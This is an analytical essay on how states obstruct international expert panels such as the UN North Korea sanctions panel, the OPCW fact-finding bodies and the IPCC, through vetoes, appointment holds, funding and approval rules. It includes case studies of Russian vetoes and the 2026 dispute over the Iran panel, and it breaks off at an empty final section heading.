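# Political attacks on international expert panels and their technical findings

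## How international expert panels depend on states

International expert panels are groups of specialists whom governments appoint to establish facts on their joint behalf, such as whether a shipment broke an embargo or whether a gas attack took place. Few governments have the laboratories, satellites or staff to settle such questions alone, and most distrust findings from another country's intelligence service. A shared panel helps with both problems. But the governments that create a panel usually control its lifespan, members and funding, and sometimes the wording of its reports, and some of them have a stake in what it finds. A government that dislikes a finding can therefore stop the work before a report appears, and may not need to refute it.

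How easily it can do so depends on the body's design, which differs a good deal among the UN panel on North Korea, the chemical weapons inspectorate in The Hague and the UN's climate panel.

### Three bodies

The UN Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea in 2006. A committee of all fifteen Council members, known as the 1718 Committee after the founding resolution, oversees the sanctions. In *Resolution 1874 (2009)*, the Council asked the Secretary-General to consult the Committee and create a panel of up to seven experts, who would work under the Committee's direction for an initial year. The panel later had eight members. Green, Gowan and Ungar (2024), in *Plugging a New Gap in Monitoring Sanctions on North Korea*, note that it always included an expert from each of the Council's five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) as well as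 from Japan and South Korea, which was unusual for a sanctions panel. A former coordinator of the panel writes in 38 North's *Imagining a Future for the DPRK Panel of Experts Monitoring Regime* that the UN Secretariat employed and paid the experts as contractors. Governments supplied much of the starting evidence, including intelligence with the sources removed, and the experts had to agree on the text of the reports. The panel delivered twenty reports before Russia vetoed its renewal in 2024.

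The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) is a permanent organisation that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty banning those weapons. Under the treaty's *Article VIII*, a Conference of all member states appoints a Director-General for four years, renewable once, and the Director-General appoints the inspectors and other staff. Member states share the costs. In April 2014 the Director-General created the Fact-Finding Mission (FFM) to establish whether anyone had used toxic chemicals as weapons in Syria. The OPCW explains that a separate Investigation and Identification Team (IIT), not the FFM, names the users. FFM experts interview casualties and doctors, examine remnants of munitions and split their samples among laboratories that work independently of one another. Governments do not approve the text of the mission's reports. By spring 2024 the mission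 had issued 21 reports on 74 alleged incidents, including the one at Douma that later divided its own inspectors, and had found use or likely use in 20 of the incidents.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is a body of 195 member governments, and the experts work for it. They assess published research and do not conduct their own. The governments elect a Bureau, which has 34 members according to the IPCC, to guide the scientific work. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and the Bureau members responsible for each working group select them. The IPCC does not pay authors a salary, and its budget comes largely from voluntary government contributions. Government delegates approve, line by line, the Summary for Policymakers, the short text that most officials and journalists read.

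### Seven stages at which a report can fail

A report passes through seven stages: mandate, appointments, money, access to evidence, drafting, approval and publication, and use. The party that can stop or weaken it changes from stage to stage.

| Stage | UN panel on North Korea | OPCW Fact-Finding Mission | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Any permanent member of the Security Council | The Director-General, or a large majority of member states | Governments that withhold consensus |
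| Appointments | Any member of the sanctions committee | The Director-General | The Bureau, and governments through nominations |
| Money | UN member states that pay late or not at all | OPCW member states that pay late or not at all | Governments that stop giving |
| Access to evidence | States that hold intelligence or seized goods | The state where the incident took place | No single government, since the research is public |
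| Drafting | Any one of the experts | The OPCW's own management | The authors |
| Approval and publication | The experts and the sanctions committee | The OPCW's own management | Governments that object to a line of the summary |
| Use | Any committee member | Just over a third of the states voting | Governments in the climate negotiations |

A mandate is the decision that creates a panel and sets its tasks, and it often sets an end date too. According to the United Nations, the North Korea panel's mandate ran for a year at a time, so the Security Council had to vote every year to renew it. Any permanent member can defeat a substantive resolution by voting against it, so a member that lacked the votes to abolish the panel could still end it by vetoing the renewal. The FFM doesn't need annual renewal. The Director-General set it up under the general authority of the office, with support from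 decisions of the OPCW's Executive Council and the Security Council and with Syria's acceptance. Opponents would probably have to win a vote of the member states to close it.

IPCC governments decide whether to produce each report and set its outline, schedule and budget. They decide by consensus, so a decision passes only if no participant objects. In 2025 they again failed to agree on a timeline for the next set of reports. Many wanted the reports ready for the 2028 Global Stocktake, a review of progress under the Paris Agreement, while others wanted more time for governments to review drafts. Both camps cited the inclusion of developing countries as their reason (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025). When consensus proves impossible, the IPCC's governing principles allow governments to decide procedural questions under the regulations of the World Meteorological Organization, one of its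 parent bodies (IPCC, 2013). In 2025 delegates instead agreed to another interim measure, which let work continue through 2026.

States can quietly obstruct appointments to UN sanctions panels. The Secretary-General proposes the experts, but any member of the relevant committee can place a hold, which blocks the decision until that member lifts it. Diplomats described this in Reuters' *Exclusive-Flouting U.N. sanctions in Africa?* (2021), when Russia was delaying the panels for South Sudan, the Democratic Republic of Congo, the Central African Republic and Mali, and the experts could not start work. Russia's stated reasons, which RFE/RL also reported, were a lack of geographic diversity and a Western bias. A hold is politically easier for a state than a veto because it needs no public vote and leaves the panel's mandate formally intact. At the OPCW, by contrast, governments vote on the Director-General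 but have no formal say over individual inspectors. The IPCC falls somewhere between the two, and *Politics of approval* traces government efforts to shape its reports back to the election of the Bureau, before anyone writes a chapter.

States fund international expert panels through assessed contributions, which members are obliged to pay, and voluntary ones. The OPCW relies mainly on assessed contributions, which it divides among members using an adjusted version of the UN scale. A member loses its vote once it owes two full years of dues, unless the Conference accepts that the arrears were beyond its control. A large contributor can cause a cash shortage long before this penalty applies. The IPCC relies on voluntary contributions, which carry no such penalty, so it is more exposed to a change of government in a major donor. However, it also needs less money to operate because it doesn't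 pay its authors.

Access to evidence may matter more to investigators than any vote. When the Security Council created the North Korea panel, it required states to report cargo inspections and seizures to the Committee, but it only "urged" them to supply the panel with other information. The FFM needed Syria's consent for physical access. The OPCW (2014) announced that Syria had agreed to accept the mission and had undertaken to provide security in the areas it controlled, so the government whose conduct was in question also helped determine where the team could safely go. The IPCC depends little on states for evidence because, under the IPCC (2013) procedures for preparing reports, authors work chiefly from peer-reviewed and internationally available literature and must justify including anything unpublished.

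The North Korea panel also had a consensus rule for drafting, so it could publish nothing unless all its experts agreed. The former coordinator says that Russian and Chinese experts used the rule to remove individual investigations and weaken analysis, and that states then became reluctant to share intelligence the panel could not use. If he is right, control over the draft also reduced the supply of evidence, and outside readers would have seen a thinner report without seeing why. By contrast, the Chemical Weapons Convention bars OPCW staff from seeking or receiving instructions from any government. IPCC authors draft autonomously but receive government comments on the second draft, and De Pryck, in *Governmental Approval*, observes that knowing where governments will object can lead authors to censor themselves.

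The bodies differ most clearly in how their reports are approved and published. The North Korea panel had to give its reports to the Committee for discussion before they went to the Council. The FFM issues a report and governments debate it afterwards. OPCW's *Executive Council Discusses Findings of Fact-Finding Mission* (2014) describes a debate on 26 September about a report dated 10 September. Governments have the strongest formal control over text at the IPCC, but only over part of it. They *approve* the Summary for Policymakers line by line but only *accept* the long chapters beneath it. Acceptance, as the IPCC (2024) defines it, means judging the chapters to be comprehensive, objective and balanced. When delegates dispute a sentence of the summary, they move from the full session to a small informal huddle or a formal contact group, and they may agree to delete the sentence.

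IPCC rules allow the Panel to record a differing view and go ahead, so a single objection is not a veto. De Pryck finds that delegates cannot change a statement without the authors' consent unless they are ready to expose the organisation to severe criticism. In one case she recounts, governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice but gave way after authors threatened to resign. Still, delegates dislike seeing their country named as the dissenter, and everyone wants the session to end, which pushes the text towards softer wording. The authors may also have to adjust the chapters afterwards for consistency with the summary.

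A published report can also go unused. The 1718 Committee acts only by consensus, and the former coordinator writes that it had taken no concrete action since 2017 on any panel recommendation about implementing the sanctions. But banks, insurers and customs services did act on the reports, which suggests that a hostile state gains less from blocking the committee when the findings are public. The committees can also stall. In August 2026, The National's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight month deadlock* (2026) reported a statement by elected and incoming members that the Council still had not agreed on committee chairs for the year. The main dispute was over Iran, but Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) adds that the United States seems to have opposed Colombia's bid to chair the committee on Haiti.

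The OPCW has stronger means of acting on a finding. According to the OPCW, if its Conference cannot reach consensus, the chairperson defers the matter for 24 hours, after which a two-thirds majority can decide. The OPCW also reports that member states have used these powers to suspend Syria's right to vote and to hold office. A challenge inspection, which one member requests against another, goes ahead unless a three-quarter majority of the Executive Council, or 31 of its 41 members, votes to stop it, according to the OPCW's *Executive Council*. IPCC reports carry no such consequences. After the 2018 report on 1.5 °C of warming, the United States stated for the record that approving the summary did not mean endorsing all its findings. At the climate conference that followed, it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in opposing a text that would have "welcomed" the report.

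### Telling an attack from criticism

Expert bodies make mistakes, and governments have good reason to point them out. A political attack, by contrast, aims to stop or discredit a finding because of its consequences. Motives are hard to observe, but looking at what the critic does helps distinguish the two.

One test is whether the critic offers contrary evidence, such as a rival measurement, a document or a specific error in the reasoning. Another is whether the critic uses the body's own correction procedure. The IPCC has a formal protocol for investigating possible errors in its reports, and the North Korea panel gave those it intended to name a right of reply before publication. The third is whether the critic applies the same standard to findings it likes. The OPCW's IIT attributed a 2015 mustard gas attack at Marea in Syria to the Islamic State group. A government that accepted that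 conclusion but rejected the team's methods whenever a report blamed Syrian forces would fail this test.

These tests measure conduct, so a critic can fail them and still be correct. A small state may have no laboratory to produce contrary evidence, and an insider may go public because the internal procedure did not work. An attack can also exploit a real fault, as critics of the IPCC tried to do with climate researchers' emails in 2009. *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel* (Davenport, 2024) reports that Russia's ambassador accused the North Korea panel of spreading "biased information" and serving Western approaches. The panel's former coordinator concedes that it relied on Western information, and he complains that its members came from a fixed group of states. He adds that the panel corroborated what it received and repeatedly asked Russia and China for their own information, but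 neither supplied any. His account deserves some caution because he was defending his own work. If it is accurate, Russia failed the test of contrary evidence but described a real weakness in the panel's sources.

### A hypothetical panel on AI weapons risk

An AI weapons-risk review panel would be an international body that checks national assessments of whether AI systems help people build weapons or mount cyberattacks. No such panel exists, so any account of how governments would treat one is inferred from how they treat other bodies. National authorities would presumably test the systems, and the panel would report whether their methods and data support their conclusions. Much of its work would concern uplift, which is how much using an AI system increases a person's ability to complete a harmful task. If a government reported little uplift, the panel might ask how many people took part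 in the trial, how skilled they were, and whether a comparison group attempted the same task without the system. Governments and companies would hold most of the answers, and some would be secret, so the panel would be more like the sanctions experts and the chemical weapons inspectors than the IPCC, which relies on published literature.

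## Ending a panel by veto

The Security Council's sanctions on North Korea have no end date, but the mandate of the panel that monitored them had to be renewed every year. A government that wanted to lift the sanctions had to win over the United States, Britain and France, any of which could veto a repeal. To end the panel, a permanent member only had to veto the next renewal. States would still be legally bound to apply the sanctions, but no UN experts would be checking whether they did.

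Russia used this power in March 2024. It had ended an investigation of chemical attacks in Syria in much the same way in 2017, and a sanctions panel on Mali in 2023.

### The 2024 negotiation

The Council had supported the North Korea panel unanimously for fourteen years. Russia and China voted to renew it even in March 2022 and March 2023, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Davenport notes, however, that in 2023 Russia raised concerns and tried to narrow the panel's work. By late that year, according to Green and colleagues, Council members expected Russia to object in the next round but did not know whether it would use its veto.

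The United States drafts the Council's resolutions on North Korea. According to Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea): Vote on Panel of Experts Mandate Renewal* (2024), it circulated a first draft on 26 February and a second on 5 March, and all members negotiated on 1, 7 and 14 March. On 15 March it put a third draft under a silence procedure, in which a text counts as agreed unless a member objects by a deadline. China and Russia both objected. The United States then negotiated with each of them separately and set a deadline of 21 March for a fourth draft, but both objected again. It scheduled a vote on a fifth draft for 22 March, postponed it shortly beforehand to allow more talks, and brought the same text back on 28 March.

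China proposed dropping the panel's midterm report, which would have left one regular report a year. It also wanted the sanctions committee to endorse the panel's reports before they went to the Council. Because the committee decides by consensus, any of its fifteen members could then have held back a report indefinitely. A smaller proposal was for the committee to report to the Council every 120 days instead of every 90, which would have reduced the number of regular Council meetings on North Korea.

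Russia asked for the sanctions themselves to expire every year unless the Council renewed them. Because the sanctions are open-ended, a permanent member can keep them in place by vetoing any resolution to lift them. Annual expiry would have let Russia end the whole sanctions regime by vetoing its renewal, as it already could with the panel. Green and colleagues write that the proposal "appeared designed to fail", since the United States could not accept it, although other members hoped it was an opening bid.

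The Americans did make concessions. They accepted the 120-day cycle and kept the midterm report but made it confidential, with an oral briefing for all UN members by 20 September. Green and colleagues describe the cut in public reporting as a concession to Beijing, which disliked reports of Chinese companies and officials breaking sanctions. The Americans also added a statement that the Council was prepared to review, by 30 April 2025, whether the sanctions were still appropriate. That gave Russia less than it had asked for, because a review leaves sanctions in place unless the Council agrees to change them.

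The panel's supporters also made concessions on missile launches. Some panel members had questioned whether they had the authority to write reports on individual launches, and South Korea proposed wording to confirm that they did. The Americans changed this to wording that encouraged such reports. After China and Russia objected, the Americans weakened it further, to a request that the panel keep the committee "informed" of North Korean violations. So even if the vote had succeeded, the panel would have published less than before.

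The United States, Japan and South Korea apparently hoped China would restrain Russia in return, or at least vote for the text and isolate Russia. On 28 March thirteen members voted in favour, Russia voted against and China abstained. Chinese diplomats argued that they lacked the leverage to prevent the veto. Many diplomats concluded that Russia had intended to veto the text all along. In April Russia suggested it might propose its own resolution on renewing the regime, but it found little support and dropped the idea.

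The panel stopped work on 30 April. The committee still exists and has the authority to collect evidence, but it needs consensus even to invite a briefer, so Russia or China can block it.

### What the panel had reported

The panel's final report, UN document S/2024/215, is 615 pages long and dated 7 March. It had "just been published" when the chair of the UN Security Council's 1718 Committee briefed member states on 20 March, according to the committee's *Chair's statement* (2024). It therefore became public during the negotiation, about two days before the vote was originally scheduled.

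The most awkward pages for Russia dealt with shipping. 38 North's *UN Panel of Experts*, a review by a writer who had worked on sanctions, summarises them. Member states told the panel that the merchant ship *Angara* was a known ammunition carrier and had moved hundreds of containers from the North Korean port of Rajin to the Russian port of Dunay. The panel also described a delivery of 300 containers from Rajin to a Russian naval facility on 12 September 2023. Supporting material it published indicated that the ship carried explosive cargo, and suggested that trains then took the cargo to a Russian military supply site near the front in Ukraine.

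UN sanctions prohibit North Korea from exporting arms, so if the containers held munitions, Russia was violating resolutions it had supported. The panel did not prove that the shipments were weapons. The 38 North reviewer finds "no irrefutable direct evidence" of this but thinks the report comes extremely close to showing it. Green and colleagues add that the panel acknowledged how hard it was to get solid information on the scale of the trade and also mentioned an allegation that Ukrainian forces had used a North Korean missile system.

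Others were much less cautious. *Russia's Veto* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, put North Korean deliveries at more than 10,000 containers of military equipment and munitions. It cited the US State Department and South Korea's defence ministry as saying these could amount to more than three million rounds of ammunition. If the panel had simply repeated Western claims, as Russia alleged, it could have used figures like these with far fewer qualifications.

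Better evidence came after the veto, when the panel made a last visit to Kyiv in April. Euromaidan Press, relaying Reuters, reported that UN sanctions monitors had concluded that debris from a missile that struck Kharkiv on 2 January 2024 came from North Korea's Hwasong-11 series. Such debris is harder to dismiss than closed containers, and with another year the panel could have looked for more of it.

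The veto also ended the panel's reporting on matters that had little to do with Ukraine, which made up much of its final report. The panel found that by the end of September 2023 North Korea had probably imported two or three times its annual limit of petroleum, for the sixth year running. Fifty-five states had called for action, but Russia and China blocked it. The panel also investigated 58 suspected cyberattacks on cryptocurrency companies, which it thought had earned North Korea about $3 billion over six years.

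### Russia's reasons and the charge of concealment

Before the vote, Russia told the Council that the panel had stopped meeting its obligations. It also argued that the sanctions no longer reflected the actual situation, placed a heavy burden on North Korea's people and had failed to achieve their aims. It said an annual review would address these problems. China supported an annual review and asked members to consider a draft it had circulated in October 2021, which would have relaxed some sanctions.

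The United States, France, Japan, South Korea and Britain gave a different explanation, saying that Russia had acted to silence the panel's reporting on "Moscow's own violations" (Japan's Mission to the UN, *Joint Statement Following Russia's Veto of the Mandate Renewal*, 2024). All five had sided against Russia over Ukraine, so their account also needs checking.

Russia's complaint about Western information was partly accurate, as the panel's former coordinator has conceded. The usual remedy for one-sided sources is to add others, change the membership or tighten the rules of evidence. But Russia mainly demanded that the sanctions expire each year, which would have left the panel's sources and members unchanged. China's proposals for closer committee oversight did address the panel, but they would have made its reports easier to suppress.

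The argument about outdated sanctions is stronger. North Korea kept developing nuclear weapons and missiles through more than a decade of sanctions, and a government can reasonably doubt that another decade would work better. But the veto did not lift any sanctions, so it brought North Korean civilians no relief, and it may have deprived them of some. George Lopez, who served on the panel in 2010–2011 and again in 2022–2023, says in USIP's *With Russia's U.N. Veto, Where Do North Korea Sanctions Go From Here?* that the panel's investigations and meetings led to new humanitarian exemptions. He adds that its evidence often contradicted Russia's claim that sanctions had caused a humanitarian disaster.

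Russia could answer that the panel was its only leverage, because the United States would veto any direct attempt to lift the sanctions. That is a coherent reason to threaten a veto, but it explains the veto itself less well, because by casting it on 28 March Russia gave up that leverage and got nothing in return.

The timing supports the charge of concealment. Russia had voted for the panel in 2022 and 2023, when the panel's members came from the same countries and the sanctions were already old. Systematic arms transfers from North Korea to Russia began later, in autumn 2023, according to a successor monitoring team's report on the website of Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Lopez traces the friction back a little further, to a short passage and a photograph in a panel report of spring 2023 about rail traffic between the two countries. The panel attributed this traffic to the Wagner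 Group, a Russian paramilitary organisation.

Lopez thinks Russia had other motives besides concealment. He believes it had also concluded that the sanctions had failed, and wanted to challenge UN sanctions more generally after coming under heavy Western sanctions itself. This seems right. The evidence about motive is circumstantial, but a wish to avoid scrutiny of the arms trade, unlike Russia's stated reasons, explains why Russia ended the panel in 2024 and not earlier.

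### The Syria investigation, 2017

The OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism (JIM) began in 2015 as a joint initiative of Russia and the United States. Its task was to identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria that the OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission had confirmed. The UN Security Council created the JIM unanimously and in 2016 unanimously renewed its mandate until 17 November 2017.

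The most disputed case handled by the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism (JIM) was Khan Shaykhun, a Syrian town where the nerve agent sarin killed more than 90 people on 4 April 2017. On 24 October, before the JIM had reported on the attack, Russia vetoed an extension of its mandate, according to the UN. The JIM's *Seventh report* (2017) followed later that month. The JIM's leaders said they were "confident" that Syria was responsible, according to an Associated Press story in Arab News, which added that Syria and Russia denied any attack. On 7 November, the JIM's head told the Security Council that it also held the Islamic State group responsible for using sulfur mustard at Umm Hawsh.

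The UN Security Council's *The situation in the Middle East* (2017) is the official record of the 16 November meeting at which members argued over the investigators' methods. The British ambassador, who opposed Russia's demands, said that Russia wanted the JIM to visit Khan Shaykhun, take samples from a Syrian airbase, and listen only to witnesses whom Syria had approved. He said that Russia had also attacked the staff's impartiality and expertise.

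The objection about the site visit had some merit. The OPCW's Director-General had already decided against sending the Fact-Finding Mission to the town because, according to OPCW (2017), nobody questioned the use of sarin or a similar substance, Syria had itself supplied material as evidence, and the danger of a visit far outweighed the value of further corroboration. But this reasoning depended on the mission's narrow task of establishing whether chemical weapons had been used. The JIM had to determine who had released the sarin, and a visit might have produced more evidence about that. According to China's delegate, the JIM declined to go because of the security risk and the time that had passed.

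The British ambassador countered that the investigators had considered alternative hypotheses, corroborated their sources and used independent forensic experts. He said they had also explained why samples from the airbase would not help. The lack of a visit is a reason to be less confident in the finding, but it does not show that it was wrong.

Ethiopia also questioned whether the JIM had been ready to reach its conclusion, Kazakhstan expressed sympathy for Russia's concerns, and China wanted better methods for on-site investigations. The United States revised its draft several times, and China said the final version called on all parties to help the JIM make site visits. Ethiopia and Kazakhstan voted for it, but Russia vetoed it. A rival Russian text, which the American ambassador said would have let Council members micromanage the investigation, also failed when Bolivia brought it back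 for a vote, according to UN News' *Security Council again fails to extend panel investigating use of chemical weapons*.

Japan tried again the next day with a draft that would have extended the JIM for only 30 days (UN, 2017). It required the UN Secretary-General, working with the head of the OPCW, to submit proposals within the first 20 days on structure and methodology that reflected Council members' views. A government that mainly wanted better methods had little to lose by agreeing, since the Khan Shaykhun report was already public and would stand whether or not the JIM continued. Russia vetoed the draft, and the mandate expired at midnight.

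This last veto is the best evidence that the technical objections, though partly valid, were not the deciding reason. Sweden had told the Council that the OPCW was still examining about 60 alleged attacks that could have been referred to the JIM. After the veto, no international body had a mandate to investigate on the Council's behalf who was responsible for them. OPCW members later created the Investigation and Identification Team to do similar work.

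### Mali, 2023

In 2017, at the request of Mali's government, the Council imposed a travel ban and asset freeze on people who obstructed the country's 2015 peace agreement. A panel of experts monitored the situation. Unlike the sanctions on North Korea, these had an end date, so a single member could end both the sanctions and the panel by vetoing their renewal.

By August 2023 Mali's transitional government wanted the sanctions lifted. France and the United Arab Emirates acknowledged the government's letter of 15 August in their draft resolution (UN Security Council, 2023), but proposed renewing the sanctions and the panel for another year. Russia vetoed the draft on 30 August, then proposed its own, which would have kept the sanctions for one final year and dissolved the panel. According to the UN meeting summary, only Russia voted for this text. Japan voted against it and the other thirteen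 members abstained. With neither draft adopted, both the sanctions and the panel lapsed.

Russia said the Council was disregarding Mali's wishes. Its ambassador also accused the panel of being a means of foreign influence, according to Ahram Online's *Russia vetoes UN resolution on Mali sanctions*. The complaint had some basis, because one of the draft's two sponsors was Mali's former colonial ruler. The Malian government's consent also mattered, because the sanctions had begun at its request.

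Mali had asked the Council to lift the sanctions, but Russia offered to keep them for another year and close the panel. Russia said African countries wanted the measures to continue without foreign interference, but the Council's three African members, Gabon, Ghana and Mozambique, had just voted for the draft that would have kept the panel.

The United States said that Russia wanted to suppress reporting on Wagner's actions in Mali. Green and colleagues confirm that the panel had reported on Wagner there and that this had angered Moscow. On 30 August Russia was willing to accept a year of sanctions without experts but not sanctions with them, which fits the American charge well. In the North Korea case, Russia's objections to the panel are much harder to separate from its objections to the sanctions.

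### What the vetoes have in common

Russia cast five vetoes to end the three bodies.

| Date | Proposal | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2017 | Extend the JIM | 11 | Russia, Bolivia | China, Kazakhstan |
| 16 November 2017 | Extend the JIM for a year, with changes | 11 | Russia, Bolivia | China, Egypt |
| 17 November 2017 | Extend the JIM for 30 days | 12 | Russia, Bolivia | China |
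| 30 August 2023 | Renew the Mali sanctions and panel | 13 | Russia | China |
| 28 March 2024 | Renew the North Korea panel | 13 | Russia | China |

Each proposal had more than the nine votes a Council resolution needs, so only the veto stopped it. China abstained every time. It often shared Russia's criticisms, and by abstaining it could let a panel end without being mainly responsible.

All three bodies had mandates with an end date, and all three had reported on Russia or on a partner that Russia wanted to protect. The JIM blamed an allied government, the Mali panel wrote about a Russian paramilitary group, and the North Korea panel was examining Russia's own arms imports. Russia's earlier support gave the experts little protection, since it had helped to create the JIM and had voted to renew the North Korea panel only a year before ending it.

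Russia also offered an alternative in each case, so it could say that others had refused to compromise. It proposed tighter control over the JIM, sanctions on Mali without a panel, and North Korea sanctions that any permanent member could end within a year. Other members found these terms hard to accept. Russia's criticisms were strongest over Syria, where several governments shared them, and weakest over Mali. It used its veto in all three cases, so the merits of the criticisms probably had little influence on that decision.

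These cases cannot show how often other permanent members would do the same, although all five have the power. Unwelcome reports do not always lead to a veto. Russia tolerated years of criticism from the North Korea panel before the arms trade gave it more to lose.

A veto cannot withdraw a report that is already public, and it has political drawbacks for the state that casts it. By the time of the Mali vote, any veto led to a formal General Assembly meeting within ten working days, where all UN members could discuss it.

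## Blocking and removing experts

A government that dislikes a panel can let the Security Council renew it and then refuse to approve its members. The panel still has a mandate and a deadline for its first report, but no experts to write it. The government can say that it is only waiting for better candidates. Russia has blocked appointments to panels on several African countries in this way. In 2026 Russia and China together kept a panel on Iran empty for months, then vetoed its renewal.

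Governments can also try to replace the person in charge, as the United States did at the OPCW in 2002.

### How one hold stops a panel

After a sanctions panel is renewed, its members still have to be appointed. The UN Secretariat first looks for candidates with particular skills, such as tracing weapons or money, and the Secretary-General's office sends their names to the sanctions committee. The committee normally considers the names in writing under a "no-objection procedure", which approves candidates unless a member objects by a set deadline. A member can reject a candidate outright or place a hold on the appointment. The process is private, so outsiders usually learn of a hold from diplomats who oppose it.

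A hold does not change the end date the Council set for the panel's mandate, so each month without experts leaves less time for interviews, travel and writing.

The four African panels that Russia delayed in 2021 had all just received new mandates, under Council resolutions 2577, 2582, 2588 and 2590.

| Panel | Council renewed it | New mandate ran until |
|---|---|---|
| South Sudan | 28 May 2021 | 1 July 2022 |
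| Democratic Republic of the Congo | 29 June 2021 | 1 August 2022 |
| Central African Republic | 29 July 2021 | 31 August 2022 |
| Mali | 30 August 2021 | 30 September 2022 |

Russia vetoed none of these resolutions. It objected only when the names reached the committees.

Russia did the same to the Central African panel four years later. It voted for the panel's renewal, which the Council approved unanimously on 29 July 2025, but then held up the appointments for six months, according to Security Council Report's *Central African Republic* (2026). Three experts were appointed in February 2026. Two started work on 2 March and the third on 6 April. Their midterm report had been due on 31 January, before they were appointed, and on 8 June they submitted a single page explaining the missed deadline. They visited the country in March and April and finished their main report before its 15 June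 deadline, but they had at most fifteen weeks to prepare it.

In late July the UN was still considering a fourth expert, on natural resources. Russian paramilitaries have had interests in Central African gold and diamonds, so this expert might well have examined Russian business. The vacancy alone does not prove that Russia blocked a candidate for that reason.

Russia justified its 2021 holds by saying that the panels lacked geographic diversity and leaned towards the West. This complaint is easiest to check against the North Korea panel, because its make-up hardly changed. Seven of its eight seats were reserved for Japan, South Korea and the five permanent members of the Security Council, which left one for all other countries, including those in Africa and Latin America. Russia had a point about how the UN fills such panels, although it held one of the reserved seats itself.

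A hold is also a poor remedy for imbalance. A government that wanted more African experts on an African panel could approve the candidates it accepted and ask the Secretariat for others for the remaining places. The Central African appointments of 2026 show that a panel can start work before it is complete. Russia's diversity argument may have been sincere, but it does not explain why Russia stopped whole panels, including any candidates who would have met its own standard.

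### A panel on Iran with no members

The dispute over Iran went further, because Russia and China denied that the panel existed at all.

In 2006 the Council created the 1737 Committee to oversee sanctions on Iran's nuclear programme. The 2015 nuclear deal led the Council to suspend those sanctions, and the committee stopped work. But Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, included a "snapback" mechanism that could restore them. As the UN describes it, any participant in the deal could notify the Council that Iran was seriously failing to keep its commitments. The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution continuing the relief, or the old sanctions would return automatically. This reversed the usual effect of the veto, because the United States, Britain or France could block a resolution continuing the relief, but Russia and China could not veto the sanctions' return.

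France, Germany and Britain started the process in August 2025. A draft resolution to continue the sanctions relief failed on 19 September, and a second attempt failed on 26 September by four votes to nine, with two abstentions, according to the UN. The UN Secretariat considers that the sanctions returned on 27 September, according to UN coverage of a Council meeting in June 2026, and it has restored the committee's website and sanctions list. Most Council members agree and hold that the committee and its panel of experts returned too.

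Russia and China say that the three European governments had no right to trigger the mechanism, and that resolution 2231 therefore expired on schedule on 18 October 2025, ending all the sanctions for good. Russia told the Council that the Europeans had lost the right through their "chronic violations" of the deal. Both governments also pointed out that the United States had abandoned the deal in 2018.

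The American withdrawal matters less than opponents of the European snapback suggest. When Washington tried to trigger snapback in 2020, most of the Council, including Britain and France, refused to recognise the attempt because the United States had left the deal, but the three European governments had stayed in. Russia's point about the Europeans' own conduct is more serious. In its 1971 opinion on Namibia, the International Court of Justice endorsed the principle that a party which does not fulfil its obligations cannot keep the rights that go with them. But Resolution 2231 contains no such condition, and if every accused party lost the right to give notice, Iran's partners could have disabled the mechanism by making an accusation. The European reading seems better, although Russia's is not frivolous.

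The committee decides by consensus, so two members who deny its existence can stop it from doing almost anything, whether or not they are right. At the time of the snapback, Security Council Report (2025) noted that some analysts expected China and Russia to contest both the committee and the appointment of experts.

In March 2026 the United States, which held the Security Council's monthly presidency, tried to revive the committee's 90-day reports and circulated a draft covering the period since 27 September. China and Russia objected to the draft, and to the month's programme of work because it listed the briefing, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026). The United States convened the meeting anyway. Russia demanded a vote on the agenda and lost by 11 to 2, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining. Permanent members cannot veto procedural decisions of this kind, so the meeting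 went ahead, but the majority still could not get the committee working.

In April the Secretariat proposed experts for the panel. Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) says that China and Russia rejected them and, at about the same time, opposed an American request to update entries on the sanctions list. Diplomats said the two countries rejected eight candidates. France and Britain called closed consultations on 30 April, but most members apparently repeated their earlier positions. In June Liberia suggested that the Secretariat report on the sanctions in the meantime. Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (2026) reported that by September the committee had not met in the year since its return, and that China and Russia had blocked its report for a fourth quarter.

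The panel's mandate was due to end on 27 September 2026, while The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly* notes that the committee has no fixed term. The United States proposed extending the panel for another year, but Russia and China vetoed the draft on 17 September. Eleven members voted for it, and Pakistan and Somalia again abstained. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026) reported that the Russian ambassador said the text had no legal basis. The restored panel had no members and had written nothing, so there were no findings for him to dispute.

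This was a change for China, which had abstained when Russia ended the panels on Mali and North Korea.

The American delegate, Jennifer Locetta, said the experts "would have shined the light" on banned defence cooperation between Iran and its partners. She saw the veto as part of a wider effort to stop reports that implicated Council members. The Times of Israel's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) reports that she cited delayed or refused appointments to the panels on Yemen and the Central African Republic. Britain accused Russia of receiving Iranian-designed drones for its war in Ukraine, which would give Russia a reason to avoid investigation. The United States also had a large stake, because it had been fighting Iran since February and wanted help isolating it.

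Russia and China's legal argument and their interests led to the same conduct, so it is hard to tell which drove it. Two pieces of evidence suggest that the legal argument was not the whole reason. The first is in the committee's records, which show that governments sent it nine requests to exempt assets from the freeze and none was refused. China and Russia replied each time that they did not recognise the committee, but they let the exemptions through. They could therefore protect their legal position without blocking everything, and they could have tried something similar with the experts. They might answer that letting a panel start work would concede far more than letting a payment pass.

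The second is the Russian ambassador's statement on 10 September, quoted in The National, that Moscow "won't allow sanctions on Tehran to be reimposed under any circumstances". A purely legal objection would depend on the circumstances, above all on whether the reimposition followed the correct procedure.

At the start of October 2026, the Secretariat and most Council members considered the sanctions to be in force, but Russia, China and Iran considered them void. On 1 October, Massoud (2026) reported in *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* that Washington was now seeking a new multilateral body to monitor them.

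### Committees without chairs

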